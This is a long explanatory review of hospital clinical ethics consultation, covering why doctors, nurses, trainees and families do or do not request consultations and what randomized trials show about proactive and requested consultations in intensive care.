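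Whether delay is a good reason depends on how long the decision can wait. If a patient is about to stop breathing, the doctor has time for a telephone call at most. But most patients in the New York series had been in the hospital for ten days or more when a consultation began, and one more day would rarely have mattered. The San Diego researchers accept that consultation can slow decisions but argue that the extra time to deliberate improves them. A doctor is right to think that a formal consultation may come too late in a hospital whose full committee meets once a month, but that belief is probably out of date in a hospital with an ethicist on call.

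A doctor who requests a consultation also loses an hour today, while the patient may benefit several weeks later, possibly on another ward under another doctor. A tired attending with fourteen patients could decide that a consultation isn't worth the hour without considering how much it might help the patient. Fleming suggests that ethicists should be immediately available for informal "curbside" conversations, in person or electronically. This would save the doctor time in simple cases, but a consultant who hears only the doctor's side may miss what the family would have said.

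### Doubts about the consultants

Doctors have some evidence that the person who answers a request for ethics consultation may not be an expert. Fox and colleagues found that 8.0% of practitioners had a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics, 40.3% had learned under the direct supervision of an experienced colleague, and 41.3% had learned independently. There is a good chance that nobody on a typical team of four has formal training in bioethics.

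These are percentages of people, not consultations. The largest hospitals perform about half of all consultations and have the most trained staff, so the share of consultations that involve a trained person is probably well above 8%. Hospitals with 500 or more beds averaged 1.61 people with a fellowship or degree, compared with averages of 0.40 to 0.68 for hospitals with fewer than 300 beds. So a doctor in a small hospital has much more reason for doubt than a doctor in a large one.

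Hospitals also rarely check whether their ethics service does good work. Only 19.1% of those with an active service had a formal process for evaluating it, down from 28% in 2000. None of the hospitals with fewer than 100 beds had one, compared with 51% of major teaching hospitals. Among hospitals with a formal process, a quarter simply had the consultants review and discuss their own past cases. Only 7.6% mentioned surveying the people involved in consultations (about 1.5% of all active services), and 14.1% mentioned a review by an outside expert (about 2.7%).

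The lack of evaluation is partly due to the difficulty of defining success. Howard Brody, a family physician who served on ethics committees for decades, told American Medical News that testing consultants' performance assumes "a yardstick of what counts as a successful resolution". A family may be pleased with a decision that the patient would have hated. Brody also said that if ethics committees were a drug, they would not be approved. The consultation process is easier to assess. An outside reviewer can check whether the consultant visited the patient, looked for an advance directive and identified the right surrogate, without deciding whether the final choice was best.

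Training has improved at the top of the field. *Clinical Ethics Fellowship Programs in the U.S. and Canada* (2024) counts 36 fellowship programs after forty years of rapid growth, and nearly nine in ten require an advanced degree or rarely accept anyone without one. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, the main professional body, now certifies consultants. Even so, 5% of practitioners nationally had a fellowship or degree in 2000, and Fox and colleagues did not find the rise to 8.0% statistically significant.

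Doctors who have used consultation are mostly satisfied with it. Of the internists, 72% thought they had learned something from a consultation and 86% would probably request one again. The San Diego physicians gave consultations a median effectiveness score of 76 out of 100. But one person there wrote that "Some Ethics consultants are much more helpful than others", and another that the consultant had yielded to a family's wishes in a way that could have killed the patient. Both had used the service, while none of the 73 physicians who had never requested a consultation ticked the box for thinking it unhelpful.

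In the German newborn units surveyed by Göbert and colleagues, staff who used ethics consultation more often also rated it as more helpful. They may have come to value it through use, or units with poor consultants may have stopped calling them. At the hospital studied by Orlowski and colleagues, users and non-users did not differ significantly in whether they thought ethics consultants had extensive training, so doubts about training don't explain who called there.

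In *Against ethical experts*, Hardman and Hutchinson (2021) question the assumption that ethicists' knowledge of moral theory and skill in argument give them an "epistemic advantage" over clinicians in discussing ethical issues. More training would not remove this doubt. If ethicists have no such advantage, a doctor has no more reason to defer to them on what is right than to a thoughtful neighbor.

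But much of a consultant's work doesn't depend on superior moral knowledge. She may find a written refusal in an old part of the record, know the hospital's procedure for a patient without relatives, or have time to let an angry son talk for an hour. A doctor who rejects the idea of moral expertise can still benefit from this work. The doubt has more force when the consultant recommends a single best course of action, and the doctor can then fairly ask for her reasons and judge them.

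### Does advice take authority away?

In 1986, while ethics committees were spreading through American hospitals, the physician Mark Siegler criticized them in "Ethics Committees: Decisions by Bureaucracy", published in the *Hastings Center Report*. One argument for his complaint is that committees weaken accountability. The attending physician has met the patient, will carry out the decision and can lose a license over it, while committee members know the patient mostly secondhand and have no further part in the case. If they shape the decision, the attending must answer for a choice that was not fully their own. A doctor can also use a committee to avoid taking responsibility.

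Many physicians feel a personal loss when others want a part in their decisions. Richard Thompson, a retired neonatologist who wrote a guide for ethics committee members, described it to American Medical News as "a feeling of displacement". The physician has the license and expects to make the decisions, but now nurses, preachers and social workers seem to want to make them too.

The usual reply is that a consultation is only advice and leaves the doctor's authority in place. The National Academies' *Society's Choices* (1995) reports that participants at a 1977 conference generally agreed that committees could be valuable as advisers to physicians and families. A position paper from the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities calls it "authoritarian" for consultants to act as the main moral decision-makers. Anita Tarzian, a coauthor of the national survey, tells clinicians much the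 same in Relias Media's *'Uh-oh, the Ethics Police Are Here!'*, saying, "If it's an issue of medicine, the medical team makes those decisions."

This reply is formally right, but advice can make that authority harder to use. Before a consultation, an attending can continue treatment without explaining why. Afterward, a written recommendation may sit in the chart, and if the attending ignores it, others may ask why. Annas and Grodin have seen this effect on physicians they know. Still, having to give reasons is different from losing the decision, and doctors already accept having to give them when they overrule a radiologist's report.

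Tarzian's reply also depends on a distinction that doctors don't always draw. A medical license gives a doctor authority to judge how likely a patient is to wake up, but no special authority to judge whether that chance is worth months on a machine to the patient. The patient or surrogate decides that, within the limits of what the hospital can offer. Some doctors fear that a consultation will take this decision away from them, but it was never mainly theirs. Doctors have a stronger complaint when a consultant strays into prognosis, or when the question is whether a doctor must personally provide a treatment that he thinks does only harm.

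Other people object that ethics services have too little authority. Rachel George, a hospital physician in Milwaukee, told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that physicians are less likely to use a committee that lacks "teeth". In San Diego, some nurses thought the ethics service just approved whatever the doctors decided. *We are the Ethics Police*, a chapter in a handbook on doing ethics, argues that ethicists should give moral recommendations when people consult them, and that preventing this out of a misguided respect for differing values will harm patients.

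An ethics service will struggle to please every doctor, because one who fears losing control wants to hear that the advice is optional, while one in a standoff with a family may want a ruling that will end it. Schupmann's interviews suggest that ethicists tend to adjust to doctors who fear losing control, because their work depends on doctors being willing to call. Ethicists without medical training find it particularly hard to win clinicians over, and one of them usually asks a colleague with a clinical background to deliver recommendations to doctors.

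One ethicist in these interviews considered taking concerns about a case to the hospital's chief medical officer, but worried that the attending physician might not request another consultation. This is a reasonable argument for holding back, because that doctor may have many later patients whom a consultation would have helped. But the patient in the current case did not agree to that trade-off and probably never heard of it.

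## Can nurses, trainees and families get a case referred?

Nurses, trainees and families may request an ethics consultation at nearly every American hospital with an active service. Nurses ask less often than one would expect given how much time they spend with patients, and families almost never ask. The table gives each group's share of requests at several hospitals. Most of the figures for families come from Relias Media's *Patients Can Request Ethics Consults, But Almost None Do*, from *Parents Struggle to Contact Ethics Consultants* (2022), and from an article by Kusterbeck on a children's hospital that tells parents about its ethics service.

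| Who asked | Hospital | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | A rural academic center, 2006 | 7% (5 of 72) |
| Nurses | The children's hospital that informs parents | 16% |
| Nurses | Cedars-Sinai, Los Angeles | About 20% |
| Nurses | MedStar Georgetown, Washington, 2020 | 41% |
| Patients or families | Western Michigan's two main hospitals | 2–4% |
| Patients or families | Cedars-Sinai, Los Angeles | About 5% |
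| Parents | Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, 2013–2018 | 5.7% |
| Parents or other caregivers | The children's hospital that informs parents | 11% |

That hospital's ethics service gets about two requests a year, so the 11% amounts to only one from a parent or caregiver roughly every four or five years.

At Cedars-Sinai, social workers made about 25% of requests, more than nurses did, although hospitals employ far fewer social workers than nurses. The same access rule applies to both groups, so it can't explain the difference. Many consultations concern relatives and discharge plans, which social workers deal with in their jobs. Social workers may also risk less by annoying a doctor.

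### Does fear of retaliation keep nurses from asking?

*Does fear of retaliation deter requests for ethics consultation?* (2008) reports a survey of 1,215 nurses and social workers in four states, of whom 602 had access to an ethics consultation service. Seventeen of the 602 (2.8%) had suffered retaliation for seeking a consultation, and 55 (9.1%) had seen it happen to a colleague. Another 182 (30.2%) had no experience of retaliation but thought it was a realistic fear. About half did not see retaliation as a problem.

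The 2.8% (17 of 602) understates the risk of requesting a consultation, because the 602 include people who had never requested one and so could not have suffered for it. If a third of the 602 had requested one, the 17 would be about 8.5% of that group.

The researchers found no association between fear and requests. They estimated that the odds of requesting a consultation were 0.64 times as high among fearful nurses as among unafraid ones, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 0.22 to 1.89. If 40% of unafraid nurses have requested a consultation, an odds ratio of 0.64 means that 30% of fearful nurses have, and the interval runs from 13% to 56%. At 13%, fear would be stopping two-thirds of the nurses who would otherwise have called. The survey therefore cannot show whether fear is a strong deterrent or no deterrent. The result for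 how often people made requests is just as uncertain (0.81, with an interval from 0.27 to 2.38).

Requesting a consultation can also cause fear. A nurse who requests one, gets shouted at and is afraid from then on would appear in the survey as a fearful nurse who requested a consultation. If there were many like her, fear would seem not to deter requests, even if it kept other nurses from making them. To avoid this, researchers would have to ask nurses about their fears first and then count their requests over the following year.

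*Moral Distress and Nurse-Physician Relationships* (Hamric, 2010) describes an earlier study by Hamric and Gordon in which nurses who had called an ethics consultation in difficult cases reported angry physicians, strained relations with colleagues, and even threats to their jobs. Nurses who had wanted to call one but had not done so felt significantly more regret than those who had, in some cases for years. The nurses who did not call had already noticed an ethical question and judged that they needed help, but they did not take the last step of requesting a consultation.

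Lack of knowledge, as well as fear, stood in the nurses' way. Hamric and Wocial (2016), in *Institutional Ethics Resources*, report that almost 38% of the nurses in the same study did not know their hospital had an ethics consultation service, although they had worked there for years, and only 25% knew how to request a consultation. They add that at some hospitals, unwritten rules let physicians or administrators block a case even though the policy lets anyone bring one.

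Nurses seem to worry about the attending physician more than doctors do. In *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*, the San Diego survey, 16.9% of the nurses who had never requested a consultation cited the attending's likely disagreement, compared with 2.7% of the physicians. Nurses report similar worries outside ethics. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, a systematic review of how nurses respond when patients get worse, found that fear of a reprimand delayed their calls for help. One nurse wanted a senior colleague's backing for "when the doctor scolds me" over calling the emergency team. Nurses probably hesitate more over a disagreement about values, because they have no measurement, such as falling blood pressure, to prove them right.

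Some services accept anonymous requests. The service at MedStar Georgetown does so when a caller fears retaliation, and its ethicists also tell charge nurses on rounds how to reach them. Nurses there made more requests than physicians in 2020, though the two groups made about the same number in the part of 2021 with available figures. But if only one nurse was with the patient on the night in question, the whole team can guess who made an anonymous request. The consultant may also be unable to use what the caller saw without revealing who she is. In Relias Media's *'Mere Presence' of Ethicist Can Encourage Nursing Participation*, an advocate of anonymous requests concedes that they don't fit well with a culture of openness.

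Ethics consultants can sometimes repair the damage when a physician reacts badly to a nurse's call. Hamric and Wocial describe a nurse who raised a concern with a physician, got no response, and called the ethics service with her manager's support. The physician criticized her loudly in front of the team on rounds. The consultants then held a meeting, where they highlighted how complicated the case was and reminded everyone that any of them could call. Within a month, the same medical team asked for help with another patient. This is only one case, and its success depended on the manager's support for the nurse.

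### What nurses notice

Nurses at Cedars-Sinai made 41 requests for ethics consultation in two six-month periods, in 2011 and 2013, and the ethics service recorded each reason word for word. According to Relias Media's *Study Sheds Light on Why Nurses Want Ethics Consults*, 39% of the requests were about the plan of care and only 15% were mainly about the end of life. Some nurses could not tell what the plan was. One patient was on the hospital's protocol for dying patients but was still getting blood and antibiotics. In another case, a team wanted to start dialysis for a 96-year-old man with metastatic cancer because his wife wanted everything done.

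Each doctor in such a case may have a sensible reason for an order, but the nurse has to carry out all the orders, so she is well placed to notice that they conflict. An attending physician is unlikely to refer a case because of his own conduct. Twelve of the 41 requests were about a physician's plan, communication, conduct or disregard for the patient's wishes, and nine of those came from bedside nurses.

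The ethics service later asked the nurses what they had found most important about the consultation. Fifteen of the 41 replied, and ten gave an answer that matched their reason for calling. Nurses who felt the consultation had failed them may have been less likely to reply.

A fictional case that Hamric discusses shows how much a nurse can know that the attending doesn't. Mrs. Smith, who is 80, goes on a ventilator after a heart attack. During a short period off it, she tells her nurse that she feels terrible, thinks her time is near and is at peace. The nurse doesn't pass this on. Mrs. Smith gets worse and goes back on the ventilator, and then shakes her head at every new drug and needle. The attending thinks that she will recover and that she misunderstands her situation.

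The attending has a point, because a head shake from a sick, sedated woman is weak evidence of a settled wish. Mrs. Smith's advance directive refuses a ventilator only if she is "in the process of dying", and he disputes that she is. But what she said when she could talk is much better evidence, and only the nurse heard it. Hamric says that in a truly collaborative team the nurse would have reported it at once, while Mrs. Smith could still discuss it with the doctor. Instead, the nurse hesitates, and the hospital barred nurses from calling ethics consultations after he last called one.

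Hamric and a physician colleague describe doctors as focused on "the survival of the few" and nurses on "the suffering of the many". Both views come from experience with patients. The doctor remembers the woman who walked out of the hospital after three weeks on a ventilator, while the nurse remembers turning and cleaning the others until they died. A nurse's request therefore adds information the doctor lacks, but it can be mistaken, as was the call to Tim Lahey about a delirious patient whose wishes the doctor already knew.

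A consultation may also change nothing. Intensive care nurses at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago called the ethics service about an elderly man who had several failing organs and whose family insisted on full treatment. The family did not change its mind, and the staff performed CPR on him at the end of his life.

### What trainees notice

Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, do much of the daily work in teaching hospitals and often have the most direct contact with patients. *Residents’ Moral Distress Is Ethical Concern* (Kusterbeck, 2025) quotes the physician and ethicist Benjamin Frush, who says this contact often comes with "an attenuated sense of agency" because the attending physician makes the decisions.

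Suppose a resident is about to put a new line into a man's neck at two in the morning when he tells her he has had enough. She notes that he is tired and plans to raise it on rounds. At nine he is asleep and the attending has eleven other patients to see, so she doesn't mention it. Nobody else heard him, and she moves to another ward at the end of the month.

A trainee has reasons to keep quiet that a nurse doesn't. The attending will evaluate her and may write her a reference. She is also there to learn from the attending's judgment, so she may assume her doubts come from inexperience. Hamric and Wocial cite a study in which medical students were unwilling to speak up about moral distress because they feared reprisal from supervising physicians.

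Hospitals usually count requests from trainees and attendings together as physician requests, so it is hard to tell how often trainees call. Some of the San Diego physicians who had not called because they were not the attending may have been residents who believed that calling was not up to them, regardless of the policy.

### How hard is it for a family to reach an ethicist?

Jennifer Walter, who directs the department of medical ethics at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and her colleagues tested how easily a parent could contact the ethics service at 190 children's hospitals (*Parents Struggle to Contact Ethics Consultants*). Research staff searched online first and found a contact for only 36 hospitals. They telephoned the others and asked to speak to an ethics consultant. Only 22% of hospital operators could give a name or number, and some callers waited up to 25 minutes while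 the operator tried to work out where to send them. Some reached a chaplain or a social worker instead. Replies to messages took an average of 5.8 business days, and the callers gave up on 16% of the services after three calls.

Real parents would probably do worse than these callers, who already knew that ethics consultants exist and what to ask for. But a parent at the bedside can also ask a nurse, and the researchers tested only calls from outside the hospital. Ian Wolfe, an ethicist at Children's Minnesota, told Kusterbeck that most requests from families there are made because a social worker, nurse or doctor has told them about the service.

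Families who hear about the service from staff seem to bring different questions from those who find it on their own. Wolfe says that parents rarely contact the service on their own, and that those who do usually have a complaint about their child's care. Most consultations that families request concern a decision they are struggling with. The parents of a very sick newborn, for example, may have no dispute with anyone but need to choose between hospice care and months of invasive treatment that might not work.

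Relying on staff lets the team decide who learns about the service. Kusterbeck describes a man with end-stage heart failure who depended on an implanted pump to stay alive. Two years after the operation, he asked his heart team to turn it off. They refused because they regarded this as assisted suicide, and since they believed they already knew the answer, they had no reason to call anyone. He called the ethics service himself. The ethicists considered turning off the pump no different from withdrawing a ventilator, which any patient may ask for. They took more than six months to bring the patient, his family and the heart team to an agreement, and the team then turned the pump off.

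Patients have reasons to hold back even when they know whom to call. Liz Blackler, who manages the ethics committee program at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, told Relias Media that patients worry about being labeled "difficult" and about repercussions for speaking up. Some may also expect a bill, although consultations are free. Parker Crutchfield, an ethicist at Western Michigan University, says that most patients who call at first assume the ethicists are on the hospital's side. He tells them otherwise, but by his account the outcome is almost never what the patient or family wants. Many of these patients may be asking for treatment that would only harm them. Still, someone who knew this would have some reason to doubt that calling was worthwhile.

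### Who decides what counts as an ethics issue?

Memorial Sloan Kettering tried to make it easy for patients and caregivers to request an ethics consultation by adding a request function to its online patient portal. Blackler, Scharf and colleagues (2024) report in *If you build it, they will come...to the wrong door* that the hospital received 74 requests, only one of which fell within the ethics service's remit. In most of the others, people asked for help with coordinating care or with hospital resources, or expressed frustration with the hospital or the clinical team. The hospital suspended the function after 19.5 months.

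The ethics service answered the requests, and its own staff judged which ones belonged to it. This is reasonable, but it means the figure of 1 in 74 partly reflects where the service draws its boundary. Doctors' frustration often leads to a consultation, as the American survey of triggers showed. A daughter who writes that nobody listens to her mother may be describing the same conflict from the family's side. Crutchfield says that patients who call seldom have a genuine ethical conflict, but that the same is true of requests in general. Patients have also called his service to report discrimination, which many people would consider an ethical matter even if another office handles it.

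The boundary probably doesn't explain most of the result, though. Even if an independent reader found ethical questions in ten of the requests, the other 64 would still have gone to the wrong place. Asking what remains to be decided once a specialist has answered would help to sort the requests. If a patient cannot find out which doctor is arranging her scan, a coordinator can solve the whole problem. If she cannot get anyone to tell her whether the chemotherapy is working, a coordinator can arrange an appointment, but someone may be withholding the answer, perhaps at her family's request.

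The wrong requests did not take much of the service's time. It received 74 requests in 19.5 months, fewer than one a week. If each wrong request took an hour to read, answer and pass on, the service spent about 73 hours to find one case. That is a lot of time for a minor disagreement, but not for a case like that of the man with the heart pump. The wrong requests also affected patients, who had written to an office that could not solve their problem and may have waited longer for one that could. A committee of volunteers with three cases a year would find even one extra request a week hard to handle.

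Explaining the service first may reduce these drawbacks. Atlantic Health System, which runs six hospitals in New Jersey, puts a brochure in family lounges and at nursing stations explaining what an ethics consultation is for. Jeanne Kerwin, an ethics consultant there, told Kusterbeck that in years of using it the service had never had an inappropriate request from a patient or family. She didn't say how many requests they had made, and there may have been few. A brochure also explains more than a portal button and takes more effort to act on. Effort alone could discourage people with minor complaints, but it would also discourage frightened or exhausted people with serious problems.

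A hospital with a patient portal could separate the two effects. It could randomly assign half its patients to see a short explanation with examples beside the request button, and the other half to see only the button. An ethicist, a nurse and a patient advocate would then sort the requests without knowing which version each patient had seen.

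## What happens when a rule, not the clinician, triggers the consultation?

In proactive ethics consultation, a rule or screening process selects the patient, and the consultant comes whether or not a clinician has noticed a problem or asked for help. The consultation can therefore happen even when a nurse is too afraid of the attending to call, or when the attending would rather manage the case alone.

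Rules that trigger consultation can greatly increase how often it happens. NEJM Clinician describes a study of palliative care at the University of Rochester, where researchers set criteria for intensive care patients who might benefit, such as cardiac arrest or cancer that had spread. In four months, 65 patients met the criteria, and their attendings requested a palliative care consultation for five of them. Over the next seven months, when the criteria triggered the consultation, all 126 eligible patients had one. There is little evidence on whether ethics consultations that nobody requested do any good. Two randomized trials found that ethics consultation shortened treatment before death, but in both a nurse had already spotted a conflict. The one randomized trial that used only length of stay as the trigger found no effect.

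### Kinds of rule

*The Wide Variability in Ethics Consult Mandates* reports a 2020 survey by Neal and colleagues of 36 leading American teaching hospitals. Eighteen had a policy requiring ethics consultation in some situations, and about 12 of those policies were written. The two most common situations were a family's request for treatment that might be inappropriate and decisions for unrepresented patients. Guidelines from critical care societies recommend committee review in both. The policies otherwise had little in common, with some covering organ donation after the heart has stopped and others covering taking sperm from a man who has died.

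Rules differ in how much they still depend on the people at the bedside.

| Trigger | Example | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | Five days in intensive care | Only the calendar |
| Treatment or device | Starting a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs | Someone ordering it |
| The patient's situation | No capacity to decide and no surrogate | Staff finding out that nobody can speak for the patient |
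| A proposed decision | Stopping life support | Someone proposing it |
| A disputed request | A family wants treatment the team thinks inappropriate | The team objecting |
| A staff checklist | A nurse answers set questions about every patient | The nurse recognizing what the questions describe |
| An alert in the electronic record | Software finds a written refusal of the treatment ordered | Someone having written it down |

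Most of these rules would not have triggered a consultation for the 82-year-old woman whose team put her on dialysis despite her forgotten refusal, because her son could sign for her and nobody disputed the plan. A checklist might have triggered one if it included a question about whether anyone had looked for an advance directive, and so might software that searched old parts of the record. A length-of-stay rule would have applied only if she stayed long enough, and by then she would have been on dialysis for days.

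A rule that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment also triggers consultations for many patients whose care raises no ethical problem. Most people who spend five days in intensive care are there because they are very ill, and their families and doctors may fully agree about their care for good reasons.

### Trials of consultation that no doctor requested

In an early study, Dowdy and colleagues (1998) compared three groups of intensive care patients in Richmond, 99 in all, who had each spent more than 96 hours on a ventilator. The first group was treated before the hospital had an ethics service, and the second could have a consultation if the team wanted one. For the third, two clinicians with ethics training went through a standard set of questions with the doctors and the care team. This group's records showed more communication and more decisions to forgo life support. *Clinical ethics consultations*,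 a review of reported outcomes, states that their intensive care stays were about six days shorter than those of the other two groups.

In *Ethics Consults*, a commentary on the study, Rubenfeld (1998) thought the design too flawed to support any conclusion about the effect. The researchers identified the comparison patients afterward from discharge codes, but enrolled the consultation patients at the bedside with their doctors' consent. Doctors who consent to such a study may already be more willing to talk about stopping treatment. Hospital stays and attitudes to dying were also changing quickly between 1992 and 1994, regardless of ethics consultation. The study also measured what doctors wrote down, which may differ from what they said to families. Rubenfeld pointed out that the consultants never met the families, and he thought "ethics" consultation was probably the wrong name for getting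 the staff to talk to each other.

Lawrence Schneiderman, a physician at the University of California, San Diego, and his colleagues then ran two randomized trials. *Ethical case interventions for adult patients*, a review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, describes both. In the first, published in 2000, nurses at one hospital identified 70 patients whose care raised value conflicts. The researchers randomly assigned half to a consultation with an ethics committee member and half to usual care. In each group, 21 of 35 patients died. Among those who died, the patients with a consultation had spent nine fewer days in intensive care and almost eight fewer on a ventilator.

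The second trial, published in 2003, used the same approach with 551 patients at seven hospitals. A consultant responded within 24 hours of the nurse's request. Nanavaty reports in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* that, among patients who died before leaving the hospital, those assigned to consultation stayed an average of 8.7 days, compared with 11.6 for the others. They also spent fewer days in intensive care and on a ventilator. Consultation made no difference to patients who survived, according to *Ethics consultations reduce time and procedures in intensive care* (2004).

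Schneiderman was also an author of the trial that found no effect, *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2013). It included 384 patients at a San Francisco hospital who had been in intensive care for five days, whether or not anyone had seen a conflict, and assigned 174 to proactive consultation and 210 to usual care. The ethicist visited the patient and family, assessed the patient's condition, ability to decide and values, and judged whether there was an actual or potential ethical problem. If there was, the ethicist offered information, emotional support and recommendations, then followed the patient until discharge. *Do we understand the intervention* describes the ethicist as having a master's degree and a doctorate in bioethics, a clinical fellowship and three years' experience, so poor training is unlikely to explain the result.

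In a fourth trial, *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation* (2014), Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 62 patients in Taiwan for whom a doctor or nurse had requested a consultation. The table compares the four trials. Its figures for days cover only patients who died, except in the Taiwanese trial, which counted all patients.

| Trial | Trigger | Patients | Days in intensive care, consultation and usual care | Days on a ventilator | Deaths |
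|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneiderman, 2000 | A nurse saw a value conflict | 70 | 9 fewer | 7.7 fewer | 60% and 60% |
| Schneiderman, 2003 | A nurse saw a value conflict | 551 | 6.4 and 7.9 | 6.5 and 8.2 | 63% and 58% |
| Andereck and colleagues | Five days in intensive care | 384 | 11 and 11 | 14.6 and 13.7 | 32% and 25% |
| Taiwanese trial, 2014 | A clinician asked | 62 | 13 fewer (median) | Not reported | 79% and 72% |

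### Why did the length-of-stay rule make no difference?

*Ethical case interventions for adult patients* classes all three American trials as proactive but suggests that their different triggers may explain their different results. In Schneiderman's trials, someone on the ward had already recognized an ethical question. The trials made it easy for the nurse to get help, so they mainly tested whether help is useful once a clinician has recognized a conflict. In the San Francisco trial, no one had to recognize a problem first, and the ethicist often had no disagreement to settle.

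The Taiwanese trial fits this reading, since clinicians there had asked for help. According to the review, the parties failed to reach a consensus in 5 of the 33 cases assigned to consultation and in 22 of the 29 others. But the trial was small, and everyone knew which cases had been assigned to consultation. It also reported a median hospital stay 45 days shorter with consultation, a difference that is hard to attribute to a few conversations.

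The San Francisco trial could have missed a real benefit for a simpler reason. Suppose a quarter of its patients had a conflict, and consultation shortened their time in intensive care by 1.44 days, as in the 2003 trial. The average reduction across all patients would be about a third of a day. The comparison included only the 108 patients who died, too few to detect a difference that small. Such a small average benefit would still be a reason against the rule, since an ethicist would visit four patients to help one, but it would not mean that early consultation never helps.

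The patients also differed, with 60% dying before discharge in the 2003 trial and 28% in San Francisco. Nurses who look for conflicts over values evidently find patients who are closer to death, for whom decisions about stopping life support are more pressing. The San Francisco trial also took place at a single hospital, where the ethicist worked alongside doctors who cared for patients in both groups. Those doctors may have changed how they treated all their patients, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

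Five days may also be a poor time to trigger a consultation. The San Francisco team chose it because, in their experience, longer stays bring ethical problems. But many patients are sedated by then, and their families often have not yet begun to disagree with the doctors. A rule meant to capture the patient's own wishes would have to trigger the consultation on admission or before a planned operation, which none of the four trials tested.

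One result from Andereck and colleagues should worry anyone planning such a rule, although it was not statistically significant. Among the 275 patients and relatives who answered a survey, 74.8% of those assigned to the ethicist rated their care 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 83.6% of the others. If the two groups were about the same size, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. The researchers assigned patients at random, so both groups should have had equally difficult situations. This means the gap can't be due to the reason the Cochrane review suggests, which is that families may be less satisfied because consultation tends to happen in difficult situations. Some families who had no conflict with anyone may have wondered why an ethicist was involved.

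### What the reviews make of it

Reviewers disagree about how far to trust these results. The Cochrane review searched for studies up to September 2018, found only the four trials in the table, and rated the certainty of every result as very low. It criticized the larger American trials for having too few patients and for measuring more outcomes than they reported. *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units*, a review of other reviews, rates the evidence as moderate to high quality and cites an average of 1.21 fewer days in intensive care, with no change in deaths. That reduction may well be about right for conflicts that someone has recognized, but a handful of trials in which the staff knew who had a consultation hardly supports the higher rating.

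Au, Couillard and colleagues (2018) included 16 studies in *Outcomes of Ethics Consultations in Adult ICUs* and found that the parties reached a consensus more often with consultation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Clinical ethics consultations significantly reduce ICU length of stay*. The researchers doubted, however, that such outcomes reflect what ethics services are for, and proposed measuring the process of consultation instead.

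*The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most recent synthesis, covers 15 randomized trials of many ways to involve families in decisions, including the 2003 and San Francisco ethics trials. Patients who died had shorter stays in intensive care, by 0.15 of a standard deviation, which the researchers say may have no practical significance. Stays overall didn't change, and neither did relatives' depression, anxiety or ratings of the quality of decisions. The small effect among patients who died probably slightly overstates the benefit of ethics consultation, because the seven trials that contributed to it don't include the San Francisco trial, where stays were 11 days in each group.

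### Is shorter treatment before death a better decision?

The trials mostly count days of life support among patients who died, and treat fewer days as a success. There is a reasonable case for this. A patient on a ventilator is often sedated, restrained or in discomfort, and if she was going to die anyway, ten days of that are worse than seven. Schneiderman's trials found no sign that consultation cut short the treatment of patients who would have recovered, since survivors' stays did not differ between the groups. In the 2003 trial, 87% of the patients and relatives interviewed and 92% of the staff found the consultation helpful. *Ethics consultations can reduce nonbeneficial treatments and costs among dying patients*, a federal summary, reports that care for the patients who died cost an average of $24,938 with consultation and $30,184 without.

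Andereck and colleagues defined nonbeneficial treatment as life support for patients who had been in intensive care for five days and did not survive to discharge. But nobody on the ward knows in advance which patients will die. Suppose ten patients each have a 40% chance of recovering on a ventilator, and four go home and six die. By this definition, the six received nonbeneficial treatment, even though the same decision to treat may have been right for all ten.

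A good consultation can also lengthen treatment. For example, a man may have told his wife many times that he wanted every possible chance, while his team wants to stop after a week. If the consultant learns of his wishes and the team continues for another ten days before he dies, the trial counts those days as nonbeneficial treatment. The Cochrane review similarly notes that some of the treatment before death was probably in line with patients' preferences.

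Counting only the patients who died also means the groups being compared may no longer be alike, as randomization made them at the start. Consultation may affect who dies, for instance if a family agrees to stop life support for someone who might have survived with a severe disability. In the 2003 trial, 173 of 276 patients with consultation died, compared with 156 of 270 without. At the usual-care rate, about 160 of the 276 would have died, so there were roughly 13 extra deaths. If all 13 patients had died without spending any time on a ventilator, the average among those who died would have dropped from 8.2 ventilator days to about 7.6. The actual average was 6.5, so 13 extra early deaths could explain less than half of the reduction.

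Those 13 deaths could easily be due to chance. The Cochrane review pooled the four trials and estimated that consultation raised the risk of death by 10%, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 23% rise. Even a real rise would not prove harm, because some patients would rather die than live for months on machines, and none of the four trials assessed what each patient would have chosen.

None of the trials' 41 measures of success covered how far patients or their surrogates took part in decisions, or the moral distress of staff. Other researchers have tested whether patients' wishes were followed, in studies of end-of-life planning that the Cochrane review cites. An ethics trial could record what each patient had said or written and ask people who don't know which group the patient was in to compare it with the treatment given. They would count mismatches in both directions, so ending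 treatment that a patient had wanted would count against the consultation.

### A compulsory consultation before stopping life support

Since 2013, Kaohsiung Medical University Hospital in Taiwan has required an ethics consultation before any withdrawal of life support. In *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 1,150 intensive care patients under this policy up to 2020. The consultants, who included a physician, a hospice nurse and a social worker, met each family and emphasized that stopping treatment did not mean abandoning the patient. Families chose when to withdraw life support, so that relatives could come to say goodbye.

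Over the period, the average hospital stay of patients with neurological illness fell from 30 days to 23, and their average time on a ventilator fell from 22 days to 15. The share of these patients with conflict between family and staff fell from 59% to 40%, and the share among other patients fell from 45% to 31%. But the study had no comparison group, and the policy was in force throughout, so these are differences between its early and later years. The number of consultations rose every year. If doctors became more willing to propose withdrawal in straightforward cases, the share with conflict would have fallen even if the consultations had no effect. The consultation team also recorded the conflicts itself. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that showing the policy caused the changes would require a separate control group.

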